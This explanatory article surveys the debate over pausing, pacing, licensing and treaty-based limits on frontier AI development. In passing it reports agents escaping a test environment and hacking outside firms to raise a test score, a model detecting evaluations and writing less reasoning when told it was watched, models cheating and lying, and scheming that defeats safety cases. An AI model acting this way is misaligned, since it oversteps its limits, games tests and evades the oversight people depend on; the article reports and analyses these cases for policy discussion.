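# Disagreements over policy for catastrophic AI risk: the arguments for and against pausing, licensing and restricting advanced AI

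## What is disputed, and who takes which side

Policymakers, researchers and AI companies disagree over whether governments should slow, license or stop the development of the most capable AI. Supporters of such measures argue that advanced AI could kill people on a mass scale or even cause human extinction, and that competing companies will not slow down unless the law makes them. Opponents reply that the measures would fail or make the world less safe. Some opponents think the danger is largely imaginary, while others think it is real and object only to the proposed measures. The dispute drew wide public attention in March 2023. In the second half of 2026, the US president, the heads of the largest AI companies and more than a thousand of those companies' employees joined it.

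### The terms

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of vital systems such as power, banking or communications. Existential risk is the extreme case, the chance of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Some people who want restrictions are worried about harms short of extinction. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave an example in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. Amodei (2026) wrote that within six to twelve months, a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) might be able to seize the entire internet through a network of hijacked machines and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

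He was extrapolating from a real case of misalignment, meaning an AI system acting against the intentions of its developer or user. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

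A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its learned parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone with the hardware can run or alter it. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans at almost all intellectual tasks, though critics dispute that the idea is coherent. People who expect it soon usually base their view on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models, in the extreme case without human involvement. A partial form of this already exists. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, examined Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers attributed much of the gain to help from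 AI, according to an Associated Press story published by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model* (2026).

The remedies need the same care, because people who argue about "slowing AI" often mean different things by it.

A pause is a halt to the development of more capable models, for a fixed time or until some condition is met. In early October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed a pause of about ten years. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, told Nautilus that manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and would make chips that can only run existing ones, so the public would keep the AI it already has. Critics of pauses often argue that they create an overhang, meaning unused computing power or know-how that builds up during the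 halt and allows a sudden jump in capabilities when it ends.

Pacing slows the growth of capabilities without halting it. In Amodei's version, companies take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. One possible tool is a set waiting period during which a company may not use a new model to improve later ones.

Under licensing, a developer needs official permission to train or release certain models. Amodei came close to this in June 2026, when he proposed giving a government agency the power to block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risk. *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that he compared the agency to the US aviation regulator, which requires an aircraft to pass inspection before it carries passengers.

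Nonproliferation, the wider category, includes any policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as licences, export controls on chips and bans on open-weight models. The United States had tried a version of it by the summer of 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. When officials found similar capabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.6, OpenAI had to postpone the general release and offer the model in tiers with limited access.

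Resilience policies, by contrast, leave AI models unchanged and strengthen society's capacity to withstand, absorb and recover from harm, whatever its source. One example is screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, in which the firms that make genetic material check whether a customer is ordering part of a dangerous pathogen. The check works the same whether the customer learned the recipe from an AI model or a textbook. The United States adopted a national policy on such screening in late 2026, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196* (2026). How far resilience can go depends on the offence-defence balance, which is whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help attackers exploit them or defenders fix them.

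### Two questions, four positions

People disagree about how grave the risk is and about which policy would reduce it. Answering one question does not settle the other, though people on every side argue as if it did. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) argued in May, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, that the most urgent disputes over AI policy are really about whether AI is a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity or the car, or a road to superintelligence. If he were right, people's forecasts would predict which policies they favor. They do for some of the people discussed below, but are a very poor guide for others.

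Some people fear that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe and want to halt its development. The best-known organization holding this position is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in March 2023 that a six-month pause was far too little and that the world needed an indefinite moratorium on large training runs. In September 2025, he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title summarizes their thesis, and called for an international agreement to halt development. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, takes the same side, although it became known for a forecast rather than for calling for a halt. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described how automated AI research might escape human control within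 a few years.

Amodei shares much of MIRI's fear but rejects a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to doubt that the technology can be built safely. His disagreement with MIRI is therefore partly about geopolitics and partly a technical judgement about safety, and he would move a long way towards MIRI's policy if that judgement changed.

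Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had moved toward a similar position in July, after the Hugging Face break-in, when he said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could harden itself.

Both men sell the product they propose to slow. A *Financial Times* column, which The Irish Times ran as *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026), listed the suspicions this raises, namely that the companies want relief from a ruinously expensive race, a cartel with tame regulators, or a way to head off rules written by others. The columnist supported a slowdown anyway, arguing that banking, drug manufacture and nuclear energy are also dangerous industries and that governments rightly regulate them. This seems reasonable, because suspicion about the companies' motives justifies independent checks on their promises but has no bearing on whether a slowdown would reduce the danger.

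Amodei also has critics who are more worried than he is. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (December 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic races towards superintelligence so that it can lead on safety as well. He argued that this draws competitors into a race on both, and that the safety standard Anthropic sets is still woefully inadequate.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt superintelligence and oppose restrictions on who may develop or hold capable models. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) compares AI to electricity, the car and the internet, and prefers resilience to nonproliferation. The history they appeal to includes a great deal of regulation, though readers sometimes take them to oppose all of it. As Thompson recounts their argument, new technologies normally produce monopolies that governments must deal with,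 and go through an early period of unsafe practice that lasts until regulation catches up, as in American meatpacking and coal mining. Others also doubt the gravest forecasts. In July 2023 more than 1,370 technologists, founders and academics signed an open letter denying that "evil robot overlords" would destroy humanity, as Taylor (2023) reported in Fortune.

The strongest counterexamples to Thompson's account are people who doubt that superintelligence is near, or that the concept means anything, but still want strong regulation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will not lead to general intelligence, though he does not rule out that machines could reach it another way. Yet in spring 2023 he signed the call for a pause, and in May he told a US Senate committee that the country needed an agency to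 review AI systems for safety before wide release, much as regulators review drugs. His book *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024) argues at length for tougher regulation.

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell are more doubtful still. Their 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* described a language model as a system that stitches together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning. Within days of the pause letter's appearance in March 2023, they dismissed its talk of powerful digital minds as a distraction from harms that companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers and the spread of synthetic media. They asked for binding rules that would make developers disclose their training data and model architectures and ensure that people can always tell when they are looking at machine-made material.

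Marcus, and Bender and her colleagues in *Stochastic Parrots*, therefore share much of Narayanan and Kapoor's scepticism. Marcus eventually asked for something very like a licence, which Narayanan and Kapoor oppose, while Bender and her colleagues wanted compulsory disclosure and no pause. People who doubt superintelligence can still disagree about policy, because there are other harms to regulate and other reasons to distrust the firms. Amodei and MIRI, who both believe in superintelligence, are also far apart on policy.

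### The dispute from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The first 1,100 or so signatories included Elon Musk, the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak (ITPro, *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*, 2023). The signatories pointed out that society had paused other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to one quickly. No leading laboratory stopped. In 2026 Amodei still thought the proposal had "made little sense" in 2023, because the models were then too weak for researchers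 to learn much from the delay.

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety protocols and keep the ability to shut those models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September after a bitter argument over whether the state should regulate models or their uses. Lawmakers then turned to disclosure, and in 2025 Anthropic backed transparency laws such as California's SB 53, which require developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. By June 2026 Amodei thought transparency was no longer enough.

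On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter and more radical statement. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably. They set no date, and the prohibition would cover a kind of system that did not yet exist rather than the next model due for release. More than 700 public figures signed at the start, including five Nobel laureates, Steve Bannon, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The AI Safety Newsletter later counted over 50,000 signatures.

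*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the staff letter of 28 July 2026, had 1,134 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies at launch and 1,224 a day later, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google's head of AI safety Anca Dragan. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

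The letter asked for a way to slow AI development, but the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, considered this one of the letter's main strengths, because people could sign it without thinking it was time for a slowdown or holding any particular view of the dangers. The Decoder also observed that the signatories disagreed with one another, and their published comments show this. Zhao wrote that the laboratories were very close to AI that could exceed the best people on almost every metric of intelligence. Laura Weidinger, who also signed, started from the possibility that AI would be as transformational as electricity, a comparison that Narayanan and Kapoor make too. In a carefully tentative official reply, OpenAI said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" if development sped up enough, as quoted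 in Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* (2026).

Amodei moved from preparing to acting in September 2026, when he wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. His plan called for embedded outside evaluators, coordination among democracies, and coordination with authoritarian states. Altman and Musk backed him within days. In the second essay, published on 30 November, he sketched federal legislation and announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model until at least January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) described the delay as an experiment with new speed limits.

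The US government initially rejected calls for an AI slowdown. President Trump told reporters in Ireland on 13 September that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He called the warnings exaggerated and blamed them on "negative forces" (MPR News, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) traced the refusal to Trump's view of AI as a contest with China, and found Congress divided and inactive. The refusal seems inconsistent with the export controls that had taken two Anthropic models out of use only months before. Apparently the administration would restrict a particular model on security grounds but would not slow the whole industry.

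Trump and six technology companies then signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, at the end of September. In December officials met the signatories and set deadlines of 31 December 2026 for having an internal team and an external auditor to monitor model safety, and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of these measures limits how fast a company may train a stronger model.

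The Congress elected in November 2026 would have to pass any binding rules over the president's likely veto. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* (2026), the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who favours such rules, counted at least 250 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even a united Democratic party would need about 40 Republican representatives and 11 senators from outside the party.

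## The case for slowing or stopping frontier development by law

People who want legal limits on frontier development propose very different limits, but most argue from the same premises. They say AI models do a growing share of the work of building their successors, while methods for making models safe improve more slowly. Some of the failures that might result would be permanent. They also say a company that stopped alone would fall behind its rivals, so a slowdown needs a rule that binds every company.

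### The premises

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. Rodriguez (2026), who presents a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, cites OpenAI's claim that its agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. Both claims are companies' descriptions of themselves, and three days of an agent's work may be worth much less than three days of a researcher's.

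In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan, analysts at the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, split the case for pacing into claims that can be checked separately: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that automating it would pose serious risks, and that building the option to slow down is a good response. In a sequel, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and their colleagues found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but were less sure how much it would speed up capabilities or how severe the risks would be. The premise that AI now does much of the work of AI research is therefore fairly well supported, but the more alarming version, in which each generation of models builds the next one faster than the last, is still a forecast.

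The claim that safety lags behind starts from the way developers make these models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model's behaviour comes from hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers set by an automated training process, not from code that engineers write line by line. Nobody can adjust those numbers by hand to give the model a particular goal. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, judge the prospects for solving hard safety problems by the progress on easier ones. Although developers have tried hard to prevent it, users can still get round a model's safeguards with carefully worded requests, and models still cheat on tasks and lie to users.

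Rodriguez adds newer evidence about GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026. Safety testers found that about half the time, Astra detected that it was in a test. When they told it that someone was reading its chain of thought, the written log of its reasoning, it wrote down much less. Developers rely heavily on testing a model's behavior and reading its reasoning, and both methods had begun to fail with Astra. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway.

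People who agree that safety lags still disagree about how far. Amodei thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Scher and his colleagues expect the safety work to take much longer, potentially decades. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, written by an Anthropic employee in a personal capacity, makes the argument they share, that safety progress takes time and developers need enough time at each stage.

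The premise that some failures would be permanent separates this argument from ordinary product safety. Scher and his colleagues think humanity could probably survive mass unemployment, AI-assisted wars, cyberattacks and even new biological weapons. Their main fear is an AI system capable enough to disempower humanity permanently. They argue that the hardest alignment problems are likely to appear only in systems that capable, when people could no longer recover from a mistake. Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its accidents, but here they might not be able to. The economics blogger Noah Smith, who published Fist and Khan's essays, is just as alarmed but for a different reason. He thinks there is a substantial chance that AI will kill most people within a decade or two by designing viruses, whether a lone nihilist, a cult or a rogue AI agent releases them.

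No one has observed an irreversible AI failure. The Hugging Face break-in did little lasting damage, and people could eventually repair even the hijacked internet that Amodei fears. The argument that a failure could be irreversible therefore rests on reasoning about systems that do not yet exist.

Competition is easier to document. Rodriguez argues that every week a company holds back, its rivals can win over customers, investors and researchers with a better model. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections. Automated research would put a company that pauses even further behind. A company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind. If its rival could run thousands of copies of an AI around the clock to do all the work of AI research, the rival might gain several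 months in the same period, and the gap would keep growing.

Even so, companies have sometimes paused on their own. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in summer 2026 to tighten security, and Anthropic has delayed training its next model. Investors did not obviously punish Anthropic, which had gone public earlier in November. The Greek financial newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reported in *Anthropic* (2026) that the company's shares rose 5% on the day Amodei announced the delay. But these pauses lasted weeks, and even the most optimistic supporters of a slowdown want a year or two.

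Companies that wanted to slow down together would also run into competition law, because an agreement between rivals to limit their own progress can look like a cartel. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* reports that Amodei's September plan asked for an antitrust waiver to allow such an agreement. So even a voluntary slowdown would need some help from the government. Amodei also thinks voluntary promises are too fragile, since a single company that backs out of its commitments could endanger the public. He made this point about the White House accord, which he otherwise welcomed, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

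The proposals rely on these premises to different degrees. MIRI's case for a treaty rests mainly on irreversibility and a bleak view of safety research, and MIRI wants to stop development before AI can automate it. The AI Futures Project's cap on research computing and Amodei's waiting period are meant to address automated research, so there would be much less reason for either if automation turned out to speed up progress very little. Proposals for mandatory testing assume only that companies cut corners under competition and that some models are dangerous. The researchers who propose building a pause mechanism into chips say the least about the danger. They try to show that a pause could work and leave policymakers to decide whether to impose one.

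### MIRI's draft treaty

The idea of a treaty predates the current alarm. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted a moratorium on dangerous AI development using principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Scher and his colleagues published a fuller draft in November 2025, with a commentary and a plan for phasing it in.

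The United States and China would lead the agreement and sit on an executive council, which could later admit other states with significant power over AI development. The goal is for every country to join eventually. Members would receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while countries that refused to join would face pressure through export controls and sanctions. The United States and China would have a special role because neither would trust an international body alone to determine whether the other was cheating, so each would also carry out its own verification.

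The limits on training are set in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations that chips perform while training a model. States would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need official approval and monitoring, which amounts to a licence, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit would have prohibited the training of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models from 2025 that took about four and five times that amount. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, and they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised AI such as self-driving cars.

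To enforce these limits, intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, inspections at short notice and tips from whistleblowers, while new chips would be tracked from the time they were made. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. By a rough calculation, a cluster of that size running at half its peak speed would take about two years to reach the upper training limit, but only about a week to reach the lower one. The rule would therefore make a large secret training run very slow, but would do little by itself to stop a medium-sized one.

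Inside the monitored facilities, inspectors would check that chips were running existing models and not training new ones. At first, the inspectors would need continuous physical access. The authors hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do some of the checking, letting owners use the chips more freely with fewer inspections.

The treaty's most contentious part is a ban on some kinds of research. The authors say they dislike the ban but consider it unavoidable, because developers improve AI through better algorithms as well as more chips. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run at the treaty's lower threshold would produce a model as capable as one that needs the upper threshold today. Eventually home computers would be powerful enough to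 be dangerous, and the authors think it would be wrong to monitor those even if a government could. Single discoveries can also bring sudden jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, saved about two years of ordinary progress.

To monitor research, governments would interview scientists, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. The authors think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also require medium-sized training runs to use methods from an approved list, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. If a country openly broke the rules, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could go on to disrupt its project. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher included destroying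 infrastructure among the possible measures.

The agreement has no fixed end. The authors suggest lifting the limits once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree that their methods work, strong controls on misuse are in place, and an internationally monitored project is set up to build advanced AI cautiously. They accept serious drawbacks. Their plan would give up the US lead in AI, risk leaking secrets during inspections, and create monitoring powers that a government could abuse. But they argue that the present course carries a greater danger of tyranny, because a handful of people in a private company could end up controlling a superintelligence.

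In November 2025 the treaty's proposers thought it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. They also warned that it might go out of date once a model could do much of the work of AI research, because states would then have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Much of this seems to have happened within a year. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers using automated classifiers to read all of a model's inputs and outputs and detect forbidden research. But running a model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors would need to monitor almost every relevant cluster in the world to be confident of detecting such research. If states did not trust this monitoring, they might have to disconnect their chips and let rivals check that the power was off, a last resort that *The Closing Window* (2026) describes. That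 would also end the public's use of existing AI, which the treaty's proposers want to preserve.

### A pause built into the chips

The ten-year pause that Fithian, Holliday and their colleagues proposed in October 2026 would require less work from inspectors, because new chips would be impractical for training AI models. The chips would restrict some operations that are needed for training but not for inference, which is the running of a finished model. Holliday told Nautilus that designers could go further and make chips that run only approved models. Neither a person nor an AI model could use such chips to train a successor model.

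The plan depends on the fact that only a few companies can make advanced chips. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the chips' circuits, and it depends on one German company, Zeiss, for the mirrors. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, three of the researchers, an economist, a statistician and a philosopher at Berkeley, argue that controls on a few such suppliers and on the chips themselves would do much to sustain a pause.

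They also think the new chips would have a market. Manufacturers can already build a particular model's learned parameters into a chip, which runs that model very efficiently. Few buyers want such a chip today, because better models soon make it obsolete. If developers stopped releasing better models, the chips would stay useful for years.

States would have to control the many existing chips that can train models until they could retire them. Fithian told Nautilus that owners would find these chips hard to hide, since a business that spends $10 million on computers will normally report the purchase to claim tax relief. He also estimated that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. A violator would need to take control of chips on that scale and convince everyone that they were doing ordinary commercial work.

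This argument seems strong against attempts to push well beyond the present frontier. MIRI's treaty sets its limit much lower, below models that people could already download in 2025, so it would have to cover much smaller projects. The hardwired pause would become harder to police as training grew more efficient, the same trend that led MIRI to propose restricting research. According to the pause proposal, the pace of these gains would help determine whether the pause could last a decade or more.

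The Berkeley researchers assume that the United States and China both want to stop, provided that each can be sure the other has. Neither needs to trust the other's intentions. They argue that, over many years, a government tempted to cheat would weigh a quick gain against what it would lose if the agreement collapsed. They admit that leaders may lack the patience for this, and that states must first count existing chips thoroughly enough. They also see a danger of monopoly, since a pause would protect the companies whose models were approved when it began, and governments would have to regulate those companies. They suggest internationally run "scientific preserves" where scientists who need to train models could use training chips openly for declared work.

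### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

An international agreement takes years to negotiate, and AI may change a great deal in the meantime, so the AI Futures Project would have the United States stop first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that the US is serious. The government would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The US would resume only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless. It would then develop AI as slowly as it could without falling behind, while trying to slow China down too.

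Lifland would accept more than one kind of deal, including the MIRI treaty, which his group calls Plan S, and the group's own Plan A, which has a much later timetable. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes Plan A as a deal in which the two countries agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and start again in 2040. During the pause, each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers would train models only in audited clusters and do their research in the open. MIRI wants to stop well before AI can match the best experts, so Plan A would allow considerably more danger before the halt.

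*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, describes four options for the United States alone. Each is harder to carry out than the one before but works better if the government does it well. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. One way to enforce it would be to make companies use all their computing power to run models for outside customers. The group sees the pause as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume.

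A cap on research computing is a less drastic use of the same idea. An AI company divides its chips between serving customers and developing new models. If the law required it to spend 80% of its computing power on customers, only 20% would be left for experiments, training, and the AI agents that help its researchers. A 100% requirement would leave nothing for development, so the cap would become a pause. Unlike a limit on human staff, the cap would also limit how many AI agents a company could use as researchers, because agents need chips to run.

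Rodriguez describes a simpler version, a slowly rising ceiling on the computing power that a company may use to train any single model. She compares it to limiting how much fuel a car can use. The car can still go faster if engineers improve the engine, and AI models can still improve under the ceiling if companies find more efficient training methods. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek matched the best American models while reportedly using a fraction of the computing power. A cap on computing power for all research should suffer less from this problem, because companies need chips for the experiments that lead to more efficient methods, but it would not solve the problem entirely.

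### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's proposals grew out of the idea of licensing. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, including researchers from several AI companies, is the classic statement of that idea. They argued that frontier models were hard to regulate by ordinary means because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly, developers could not reliably prevent misuse once a model was in wide use, and a model could spread beyond anyone's control. They proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report, and ways to enforce compliance. One option was to require licences to deploy frontier models, and perhaps to develop them. Scher and colleagues object to licensing because nobody, including the regulators who would issue the licences, knows how to align advanced AI.

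In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His essay of 30 November went further into what companies do before release. A company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or started to use one internally, and publish serious incidents the model caused. Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would also test the models. Outside evaluators would work within each company, with roughly the access of an employee, to check whether it followed the safety practices it described.

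In addition to these requirements, Amodei proposed a general power for the government to block a model's commercial release, or to stop a company from training it or using it internally, if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Officials would have to follow a set procedure, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. This power would be slightly weaker than a licensing requirement, because a developer could go ahead unless the government intervened.

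The waiting period is the most novel part. Amodei points out that companies have used AI in minor ways to improve AI for years, such as by writing code that filters training data, and sees no need to ban this. He wants to prevent only the extreme form of recursive self-improvement, so his rule would apply only to a frontier model significantly more capable than earlier ones. For the first 60 to 90 days, its developer could not use it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models, and an agency could extend this period substantially. Amodei compares the delay to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away, and says it would give people time to test the model and improve its safeguards.

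Under his remaining principle, the government could block the training or use of a model that passed certain capability thresholds without a matching improvement in its safeguards. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes this as requiring companies to meet safety thresholds before they can advance their models further, which comes close to licensing. In the same article, Representative Greg Casar responds that the country must ban AI too powerful for humans to control. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently. MIRI, by contrast, would allow it to be built once researchers know how to do so safely.

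Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. He would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they have followed the new rules. He also wants tighter export controls. The waiting period does not depend on China's agreement, though his September essay suggested negotiating with China step by step. The New Indian Express describes four levels, beginning with a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons and ending with a full pause, which seems to conflict with his later statement that a pause would be undesirable.

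Anthropic has begun to apply some of these principles to itself. It plans to test a 14-day waiting period, much shorter than the one Amodei wants in law. According to InfoCom, dozens of Anthropic's technical staff have moved to alignment, security and monitoring work, and more than 100 others are due to join them. Amodei said that no safety incident caused the delay to Anthropic's next model, and that the company was using the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its learned parameters from theft.

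Mowshowitz supports the requirements on assessment, testing and evaluators but doubts that they would force a reluctant company to do anything. He does not see how to specify a risk report that xAI or Meta could not game. He says even Anthropic has written one safety framework to satisfy California's law and uses another for its real decisions. He also finds that companies have not given embedded evaluators everything they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. These problems are reasons to write detailed duties and penalties into the law. Outside scrutiny may still be useful, and he credits the companies' existing risk reports with revealing facts that embarrassed them.

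Fist and his colleagues want the government to prepare for pacing without yet imposing it. Officials would define the point at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. They would give any company that crossed it incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. The Institute for Progress also wants the US to use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Fist and his colleagues favour measures that would be cheap or useful even if the danger proved exaggerated, because they are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm.

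### Computing limits or evidence of safety

Lifland and Amodei agree on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Lifland supports the risk assessments, the testing and the embedded evaluators. He thinks the government should be able to block dangerous models, although he expects officials to make contested judgements because the science of risk assessment is immature. He also supports the waiting period but would make it longer, because his group's modelling suggests that 60 to 90 days would delay the most important milestones by only a few months.

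Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much time safety needs. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and Lifland reads him as believing that a slowdown within the US would be enough. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. He does not expect researchers to be confident within a year or two that they can align a superintelligence, even with AI helping them. Since he believes the American lead over China is much shorter than the time needed, he concludes that the US probably needs an international deal. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives reasons to think the US could slow down alone and stay ahead, but a lead of months would not provide the years Lifland wants.

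Supporters of a slowdown also disagree about what should trigger it. *AI breakout time* sets out laws that could freeze every company at its current level, let the others catch up with the leader before all of them stop, forbid development past a dangerous capability, or limit chips and training runs. Amodei's approach depends on a threshold and on evidence that safeguards have kept up. In its most demanding form, a developer has to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The AI Futures Project prefers to cap research computing, and titled one of its posts *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*.

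Rodriguez points out that evidence-based thresholds delay a company for exactly as long as necessary. A company that can prove its model safe loses almost no time, and one with a serious problem waits until it has solved it. But she doubts whether anyone can supply that proof. A model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested. The dangerous model may also already exist by the time a company reaches the threshold, and somebody could steal it.

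*AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* shows how demanding the proof of safety might be when the concern is scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims and works against its developers. Even under some very optimistic assumptions, a company would need evidence 13 times as likely to appear if the system were safe as if it were dangerous to bring the existential risk down to 0.25%. Under Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, evidence of roughly that strength would reduce a 3% risk to 0.25%. A company might reasonably think there was an 80% chance that its model was not scheming and still have no way to find out whether it was right.

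A limit on computing power avoids this problem because nobody has to judge how safe a model is. Officials can choose a figure before a dangerous model exists, and inspectors can check how much computing power a company used. But the limit will sometimes hold back a company that has solved its safety problems, or fail to stop one that has found a more efficient and more dangerous method. The AI Futures Project seems to have the stronger argument as long as tests remain as unreliable as Astra's testers found them, but better tests would strengthen Amodei's.

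Both approaches require regulators to work on site. Amodei compared his proposed speed limit to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre training a new model looks from outside exactly like one answering users' questions. A computing cap would therefore need the embedded evaluators, which Lifland and Amodei both support, as much as a safety threshold would.

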